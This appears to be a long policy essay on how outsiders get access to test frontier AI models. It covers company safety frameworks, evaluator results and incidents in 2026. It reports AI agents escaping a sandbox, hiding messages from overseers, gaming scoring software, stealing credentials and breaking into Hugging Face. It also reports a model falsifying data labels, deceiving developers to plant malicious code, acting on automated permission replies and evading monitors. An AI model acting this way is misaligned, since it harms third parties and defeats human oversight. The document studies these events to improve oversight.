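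The objection is partly out of date for defenders, but it still holds for safety researchers, whom none of these measures was meant to reach. A large university with a security certificate, a lawyer and a named supervisor would find it as hard as a small charity would to explain which listed purpose its refusal experiment served. Either company could fix this without weakening its identity checks by accepting model evaluation as a purpose and asking researchers for a list of prompts to approve, much as it now asks security teams which systems they may attack.

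## Testing by evaluators the company selects

A selected evaluator such as SecureBio can get an unreleased version of a model with the safeguards off, but the company decides who tests, which version they get, when they start and how long they have. An independent researcher chooses her own question and start date but has to work with the public product.

Those decisions affect the results. An evaluator with three days may miss a rare behaviour that would have turned up in a month. Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose next model they hope to test, whereas a researcher with an ordinary account doesn't need an invitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security laboratory Irregular, thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". This is not evidence of bias, and the paper also warns that attackers could use Astra against real systems.

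### What the companies promise

OpenAI's framework describes automated capability tests and "deep dives". The automated tests come first, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies, or assessments by independent evaluators.

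If OpenAI decides that a release warrants this deeper testing, it promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". It promises outside testing of safeguards if it thinks the release warrants it and if high-quality testers are available, and adds that it "may" seek such tests particularly for models above High. Because OpenAI judges whether the testing is warranted and feasible, an evaluator it turned away would have trouble showing that OpenAI had broken a promise. The clauses would even allow OpenAI to release a Critical model that no outsider had tested.

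OpenAI's framework also doesn't specify which version of a model an outside evaluator should get. It does state that capability tests should use the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Because OpenAI lists outside assessments among its deep dives, and deep dives among its capability tests, an evaluator could argue that this standard applies to her too. That is probably her best argument from the text for getting a helpful-only version.

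Google promises less. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will analyse the risk with internal and external experts "as needed". Where appropriate, it may also consider external evaluations and engage governments and other outsiders. Experts can advise Google without running the model, so even a firm promise to consult them would not guarantee outside testing.

Anthropic has promised rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which encourages outsiders to test its safeguards. This testing doesn't require a version of the model without safeguards, and it shows how well the safeguards work rather than what the model could do if they failed. Outsiders who review Anthropic's Risk Reports judge the company's evidence and need not produce their own.

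### Who tested Astra

OpenAI gave outsiders much more access to Astra than its framework required. The system card describes work by nine organisations, including four unnamed red-teaming firms.

| Tester | Subject | Version and safeguards | Chain of thought | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Out-of-bounds attacks, sabotage, readability of reasoning | Not specified | Raw text | "Limited", no figure | Simulated settings; monitoring tests on agents not completed |
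| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; safeguards not specified | Visible for two days | Three days | Astra often suspected a test |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Run settings not published |
| SecureBio | Biological abilities and refusals | Pre-release and helpful-only versions without classifier guards; two versions with safeguards | Not specified | Not specified | Practical value of its most worrying result uncertain |
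| Gray Swan | Instructions hidden in material an agent reads | Version with safeguards | Not specified | Not specified | One type of attack |
| Four red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | Safeguards on, with feedback on what blocked a request | Not specified | Not specified | Counted only jailbreaks that met set criteria |

The system card doesn't mention any of these testers fine-tuning Astra or reading its activations. The deepest access it reports is to the helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought, and it lists no tester with both. A group checking whether Astra was hiding an ability could read its reasoning or use the version without refusals, but could not try the short training runs that have exposed hidden abilities in experiments on other models.

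For some questions, the right version to test is the one with its safeguards on, because customers use that version and need to know how often it fails. Gray Swan studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent follows them instead of its user. It used 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

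SecureBio needed several versions because it studied both ability and refusal. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. With the classifier guards off, Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

That virology score came from a version that sometimes refused, even though SecureBio also had the helpful-only version. SecureBio left the refused questions out of the score. When OpenAI ran 322 of SecureBio's virology questions itself, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right. Leaving refusals out gives a number between the two, but it assumes that Astra would have done about as well on the questions it refused as on the rest. The refused questions may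 well be the more dangerous ones. A score from the helpful-only version would have avoided this problem.

### What more time and visibility would show

Apollo's three days were enough for a large number of runs. In one task, Astra labelled data for a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, and it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had tested Astra only 100 times too, its chance of seeing even one falsified label would have been

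1 − (1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

It would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance. The number of requests an evaluator is allowed can therefore matter as much as the number of days it has. OpenAI gave Apollo what the system card calls high-throughput access.

At Astra's highest reasoning setting, its chain of thought also showed that it suspected a test in 50.6% of samples. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with real users, and more runs would not have solved this problem. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

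Apollo knew how often Astra suspected it was being tested only because it could read Astra's reasoning. It could not say whether Astra suspected this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. Apollo had never had access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. When a company withholds one model's chain of thought, it also makes the next model harder for outsiders to judge.

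The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the raw text to examine a different kind of misbehaviour. It put Astra in simulations of a hard hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some of the 60, it invented false identities and first made honest contributions to a software project so that the developers would trust it and accept malicious code.

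Astra often asked for permission before taking certain actions, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In its raw reasoning, AISI found cases in which Astra had recognised that the replies were automated. Without that reasoning, its actions could have passed for a misunderstanding. The reasoning also showed a weakness in the experiment, because Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets it has identified as fake, the finding is much less alarming. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

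AISI ran out of time on a related question, whether Astra can evade the systems that monitor it. It did establish that Astra had improved at two skills that would help it do so. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems rated at 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. Astra could also follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, up from 48%. But AISI could not complete tests in which Astra worked as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model actually evades monitoring. OpenAI released Astra to the public with that question open to outsiders, although its own staff had found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

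### When insiders find more than outsiders

The four red-teaming firms had better access than any customer, but they found no jailbreak that met the agreed criteria, which covered how many kinds of forbidden request the jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's performance. OpenAI's own red-teamers did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations.

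Much of the internal team's work used Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's confidential safeguard policies. OpenAI acknowledges that this made jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from the model's answers alone. The internal team also had far more computing power. One measured part of its automated search took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or almost 23 years on a single graphics processor. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, an outside firm would pay about $200,000, not counting the cost of the models that wrote the attacks.

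OpenAI doesn't say whether the internal jailbreaks would have met the criteria it applied to the firms, so the comparison is not exact. It still suggests caution about the common claim that several outside firms tried to break the safeguards and failed. A determined attacker wouldn't have the internal team's access either, which is a good reason to test without it. But attackers can take months, and extra information can partly make up for a tester having only a few days.

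Irregular's work shows a similar gap in measuring ability. It ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, without planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and some predictions were evidently wrong for Astra, which did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

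Attacks on hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI's own experts had tested Astra on such targets, letting it use up to 64 copies of itself and giving it no technical guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

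The two sets of tests used different targets, and Irregular doesn't report how long its runs lasted, which version of Astra it tested or what safeguards were on. Readers therefore can't tell whether Irregular's targets were harder or its set-up was weaker. The uncertainty made little difference here, because OpenAI relied on the more worrying result and rated Astra Critical. But if OpenAI had wanted to give a lower rating, it could have cited an outside laboratory's tests, in which Astra compromised no hardened target. Evaluators should therefore publish their run times and settings, and a company that wants a reliable answer should give outsiders at least the set-up its own experts used.

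### The British cyber range

The strongest outside evidence about a Critical model came on 1 December 2026, three months after Astra's release, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers can stage attacks without harming anyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

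AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. For Zero Energy, the institute followed many of the practices it would expect of a well-defended company and did not plant a way in. To get through, a model would have to find a route the designers did not know about.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
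| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model use | – | $429 | $168 |

In one run, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

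Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public could do. No human defenders watched the network or responded to the intrusion. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

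These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the test is good evidence of a large jump in ability between the two generations. AISI concluded that the test supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It is still unknown whether either model could break into a similar network with alert defenders.

A researcher with a public account could not have obtained this result, because the safeguards would have stopped the attack long before it succeeded. The result depended mostly on having a version of the model with its cyber safeguards off, enough time, and a realistic network to attack. It did not require access to the weights or activations. Building the network cost more than running the model, which comes to about $2,000 for 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost.

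Evaluators also depend on the length of their access. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. It must have run several attacks at once, because 12 consecutive runs of 15.4 hours each would have taken nearly eight days. A tester with only Apollo's three days could have finished a typical run on the slower GPT-6 Astra, but would not have had time to fix a set-up mistake and repeat the run.

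OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 is dated four days after the test ended, so AISI's findings could have reached the company before the release. The public saw the findings two weeks later. They were still useful to people who run real networks, and the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

### Security demands on testers

Turning off safeguards for a test can endanger people outside it. AISI set several models a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In July 2026, its staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

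Private testers have made mistakes too. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, said that Irregular mistakenly ran some tests without isolation controls. The firm corrected the error the same day. Companies are not reliably safer than the outsiders they supervise. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI's production safeguards were off for testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

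On 7 August, three days after AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI said it would give outside testing partners recommended security controls for "higher risk evaluations and workloads". It did not list these controls in the announcement or say whether a tester who could not adopt them would lose access. It did list the controls it was applying to its own work on Astra, which are a reasonable guide to what it might recommend. They include isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, closer monitoring, and encryption and other protections for the weights.

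Protecting the weights would require nothing of most testers, because they reach the model through an interface and never hold a copy. But they do run the computers that execute the model's code, and an attack could escape from those computers. An isolated environment needs separate machines, local copies of any software the model might try to download, and a connection that carries only messages to OpenAI. Someone then has to attack the environment to check that it is secure.

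For a laboratory of five people, staff time would be the main expense. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and needs three months to build and test the environment, the laboratory spends $45,000 before its first run, more than 20 times the cost of the 12 Zero Energy runs. In August, OpenAI's internal monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. At that ratio, monitoring a $10,000 experiment would cost another $2,000. If somebody must be ready to stop a run at any hour, a 43-hour attack would take six eight-hour shifts, so at least one of the five would have to work more than one shift.

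These figures rest on rough assumptions about salaries and methods, and a group that already has a secure environment would pay much less.

 ​The cost falls hardest on new groups, which have to pay it before they know whether OpenAI will choose them.

OpenAI could reduce the cost by lending testers one of its own environments. But OpenAI could then see their experiments, including questions they might want to keep secret so that the company couldn't train future models on them. A shared facility run by a university or a government institute would avoid that problem, and several small groups could split the cost.

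Access to a model's raw reasoning can also make a test safer. AISI planned to monitor its cyber tests by reading summaries of the model's reasoning, but warned that this might not work if summaries kept going missing, as they often did on long hacking tasks. With the raw reasoning, its staff could have a better chance of noticing that an agent was planning to leave the test network. OpenAI's own monitors read Astra's raw reasoning for the same purpose. A company that asks evaluators for stronger monitoring therefore has a good reason to give them the raw reasoning.

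### Government institutes and private groups

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. Its long record and public funding let it do work that would be difficult for a small private group, such as spending five months on a single test with help from the national cyber agency.

It can also give rival companies' models the same test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, completing all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts. Results like these are more useful for comparing companies than the scores they publish from their own tests. AISI expects to test other companies'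 models on Zero Energy too, but its first results cover only OpenAI's.

Private groups tend to know one field well. SecureBio has its own tests of virology and of how well a model can evade DNA order screening, and Apollo concentrates on deception. Private groups can also disagree with a government's priorities. A government institute that works closely with a national cyber agency has good reasons to study attacks on company networks, but may have less time for questions like whether a model falsifies research data.

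Government testers also depend on the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its pre-release tests under voluntary agreements, so it needs the developers' continuing consent. OpenAI's clauses on third-party testing make no special provision for governments, and Google mentions governments only as outsiders it may engage where appropriate.

If OpenAI stopped inviting a private evaluator, the evaluator would lose its access and perhaps much of its work. A government institute would also lose access, but it could tell ministers, who have other ways to put pressure on a company. This probably makes it easier for an institute to publish an unwelcome result, and may make it harder for a company to turn an institute away.

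Familiarity with the company helps both kinds of tester. OpenAI's four red-teaming firms had worked with it across several launches, which OpenAI values because the firms learn its policies and safeguards and can refine their attacks. A firm that starts with that knowledge wastes less time in a short testing period. But this preference makes it hard for new testers to get in. OpenAI's clauses on outside testing give no instructions for applying, so a group with a promising new method would have to persuade the company to give it access without any results from the company's unreleased models.

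## Models used only inside the company

OpenAI invited outsiders to test Astra because it was preparing to release the model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so there was no upcoming launch that might have prompted outside tests.

Companies keep models from the public at several stages. During training, staff save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they may test before anyone has decided whether to sell the finished model. Internal deployment begins when staff use a model for work such as writing code or running experiments. According to Agentpedia, OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had paused limited internal access to a model after failures on long tasks.

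A company may also give a few outsiders access to a model while withholding it from everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported. Shortly before Astra's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full access to the model's cyber abilities included the US government and members of OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

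Finally, a company can withhold a model permanently. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and even its own researchers lost access.

### Why the danger can come before release

Companies measure a model's most dangerous abilities with safeguards off, as OpenAI did with the prototype. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during a hacking benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Customers therefore use the model in a much safer setup than the one in which staff first discover what it can do.

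Training can also produce dangerous behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including cheating that the scoring software misses. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training had then reinforced this behaviour.

Internal models may also have access to things that customers can't reach. In its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside major AI companies. A model that staff use widely there could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. An outsider with a public account can't observe how a model behaves with such access, because the public version doesn't have it.

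### What the frameworks require at this stage

OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that it deploys only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. For cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned actions before large-scale internal use of models at the High capability threshold, and during development of models at the Critical threshold.

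The Hugging Face incident showed that the rule for High models doesn't make clear whether testing counts as use. GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, took part in the break-in while the agents were running a benchmark, so OpenAI could argue that it was testing the model and had not deployed it. But the benchmark involved tens of thousands of agents, which is large-scale use by any ordinary measure. If testing doesn't count as use, the rule doesn't cover a setting in which companies deliberately remove safeguards.

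None of these rules requires OpenAI to tell outsiders about an internal model or give them access to it. OpenAI told the US administration in August that it planned to delay Astra, but a White House official told Axios that the company had done so voluntarily.

Google ties its main assessment to a model's first external deployment, so a model that never leaves the company may never trigger it. Google requires mitigation for high-risk internal use only on the track that covers AI research and misalignment. If only staff used a model that had reached the critical capability level for cyberattacks, the framework would call for protecting the weights but not for a safety case on misuse. Google aims to inform governments about serious unmitigated risks, but it does not firmly promise to report internal use, or promise to give outside researchers access.

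Anthropic comes closest to having a duty to tell outsiders about internal models. Its Risk Reports cover certain internal models, and it publishes an analysis within 30 days of concluding that one of them poses significantly greater risk. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff begin using the model. Outside researchers can read the analysis but still can't prompt the model.

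A 30-day reporting deadline is also long when a model can attack other systems. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, so a report due a month later could have explained the break-in but would have come too late to warn anyone about it.

Laws may add duties that the frameworks lack. Anthropic, for example, handles California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, in a separate compliance document.

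Companies have already admitted outsiders without waiting for a launch. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a pilot in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined each company's internal use as a whole instead of one model about to launch. None of the three frameworks commits its company to repeating the assessment.

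### How agents escaped OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. They were not supposed to use it to communicate with one another or to reach the open internet.

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began replying, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant these signs were.

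OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes another missed chance on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

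Heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down on 4 July. The next day, security staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The agents found a new way out on 8 July and rebuilt their message board by hiding messages in folder names. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents looked for ways to fool the scoring software instead of giving up.

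Agents found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and outside its task. Some agents refused to take part. Others then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July.

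OpenAI already used software to monitor chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI later tested its current monitors on records of the incident, it concluded that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

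### What outsiders learned, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory | Its software had a serious flaw |
| 16 July | The public, from Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into the company |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | The public | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" took part |
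| 28 July | The public | OpenAI had never meant to release the more capable model; agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 29 July to 16 August | Three outside investigators | The agents' messages and reasoning |
| August | The audience at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had been using message boards in training since May |
| 26 August | The public | A detailed timeline, including the missed warnings |

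OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came eight weeks after its agents first escaped to the internet. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July.

The first public account was also incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

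Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that saw the board and declined to help. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records it had found by searching for use of the board.

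The investigators could not query the prototype. OpenAI had shut down the models in the prototype's family by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, four days before the investigation began. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not change the instructions to see whether the agents would behave differently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

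OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting decisions. A guaranteed right to investigate would reduce that pressure, but no framework grants one.

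### Pausing and restarting work

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower, safer way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately. These limits were in addition to the two-week training pause.

Astra had played no part in the break-in, but after the finding in August that it might be Critical, OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions, applying its strictest security controls to Astra, its specialist cyber models and other cyber-related work.

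The new sandboxes had to confine both code written by a model and software that an attack might compromise. OpenAI designed the network so that breaking one part would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that agents might exploit, as they had exploited Artifactory.

Monitoring now began with classifiers that read the model's activations at every token. They passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examined the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work.

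Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone stopped an agent. That would have been fast enough in July, if OpenAI is right that the monitors would have given more than a day's warning. It might be too slow for an agent that already had a stolen password.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, and resumed smaller training runs and evaluations before its largest planned run. This order let staff test the safeguards before using them on the largest run. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It did not publish the results that had persuaded it to restart.

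OpenAI's announcements mention no outside body that had to approve a restart, although the company briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee and took advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also didn't say whether an outside researcher's experiment would count as safety work and move to the front of the queue.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the discoveries to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

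Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that there was a real discovery. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reported that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The agency's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported that, without those details, people had speculated online, and some feared that banks were only days or weeks from becoming vulnerable.

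Governments could therefore examine at least some information about the weaknesses, but neither the joint statement nor the British agency's comments mention anyone outside the companies using the models. A cryptographer can check whether a weakness is real from the mathematical argument alone, so outsiders can check Anthropic's separate published papers on lattice cryptography. But someone has to run the model to learn how often it finds such weaknesses or how much human help it needs.

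The frameworks give an outside researcher little basis for asking to do so. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and OpenAI's Critical level covers working exploits and complete attacks. A flaw in the mathematics of a widely used algorithm could endanger many systems without being a working exploit or a complete attack. If Anthropic found that its internal model posed significantly greater risk, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days. Because the companies won't say when they made the discoveries, outsiders can't tell whether any such deadline has passed.

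An outside cryptographer could still measure this ability without the company revealing any attack on a real system. She could design 50 new ciphers, plant weaknesses in half of them and send them to the company. Staff would run the model in isolation and tell her only which ciphers it had broken. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high score would not prove that the model could break a cipher in common use. But she could repeat the test on later models to see how quickly they improved.

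### Secrecy and the release trigger

Companies have good reasons to keep some models closed. In the cryptography case, attackers who learned even the name of an affected algorithm would know where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI expect moving their own systems to newer standards to take until the first half of 2027. Each additional person who knows the details could leak them before others have moved their systems.

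Outside testing can create dangers too. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (2026), a model that Meta was still developing reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its test. Meta disclosed the incident in August. An unfinished model may have few built-in safeguards to limit the damage from such a mistake.

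There is also a practical objection to requiring an outside test of every checkpoint. A company may save many checkpoints in a single training run, and most will never matter to anyone outside it. Small evaluators would spend their time on models that the company was about to replace.

But a model used only inside the company can still affect people outside it. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no prior connection to the prototype. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A rule that requires outside scrutiny only once a model is released applies too late for models like these, and never applies to a prototype that the company doesn't release.

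Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to giving outsiders a working model or the details of an attack. They are much weaker reasons not to tell a government institute that a model has escaped its test environment. A company could send that warning without sharing weights, prompts or exploit code. It could also let a few investigators read the agents' reasoning on its premises, as OpenAI did within days of discovering its role in the break-in.

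A framework could tie this duty to specific events inside the company. Bypassing a sandbox would count, and giving a High model tools for large-scale internal use could too. Ordinary checkpoints would not trigger the duty, so evaluators would not have to examine every version. If OpenAI had been required to report the escape of 26 May, an outside institute could have had more than six weeks to ask questions before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

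The warning would still have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising what they had seen. One team noticed the forbidden internet access in May, and the people on call in June knew about the message board but let the run continue. A duty to notify outsiders could fail in the same way. But it would give the employee who first notices an escape a specific question to ask her managers, whether the company has to report it, and a deadline for the answer.

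## Review of confidential evidence by outsiders

The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in read what the agents had written but never ran the model. Reading a company's evidence about a model can reveal things that testing the model misses, and vice versa.

Records cover what happened when no outsider was watching. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An evaluator who tested the public product during that time would presumably have found the classifiers working.

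A company's files cover only what its staff thought to investigate. If nobody tested whether a model falsifies research data, a careful reader may notice the gap but can't fill it without testing the model.

### Anthropic's review clause

Of the three companies, only Anthropic commits in its framework to letting outsiders review its confidential evidence about a model's risks. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must complete an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

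Outsiders have no say in whether a model counts as highly capable or a report as significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much important information that someone reading only that version couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic is right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide whether a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

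Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, whatever the model's abilities. The results may stay private.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but must consult the board and get the trust's approval. The reviewers must know how evaluations of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, and says this should exclude teams that depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

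Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It may divide the sections among several reviewers. It redacts their copy only where needed to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers judge the evidence, the reasoning, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may publish any other concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

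The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and make the decisions that depend on it before external reviewers receive it. They don't have to wait for the external reviews, though a critical one could persuade them to reconsider. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust complete their own.

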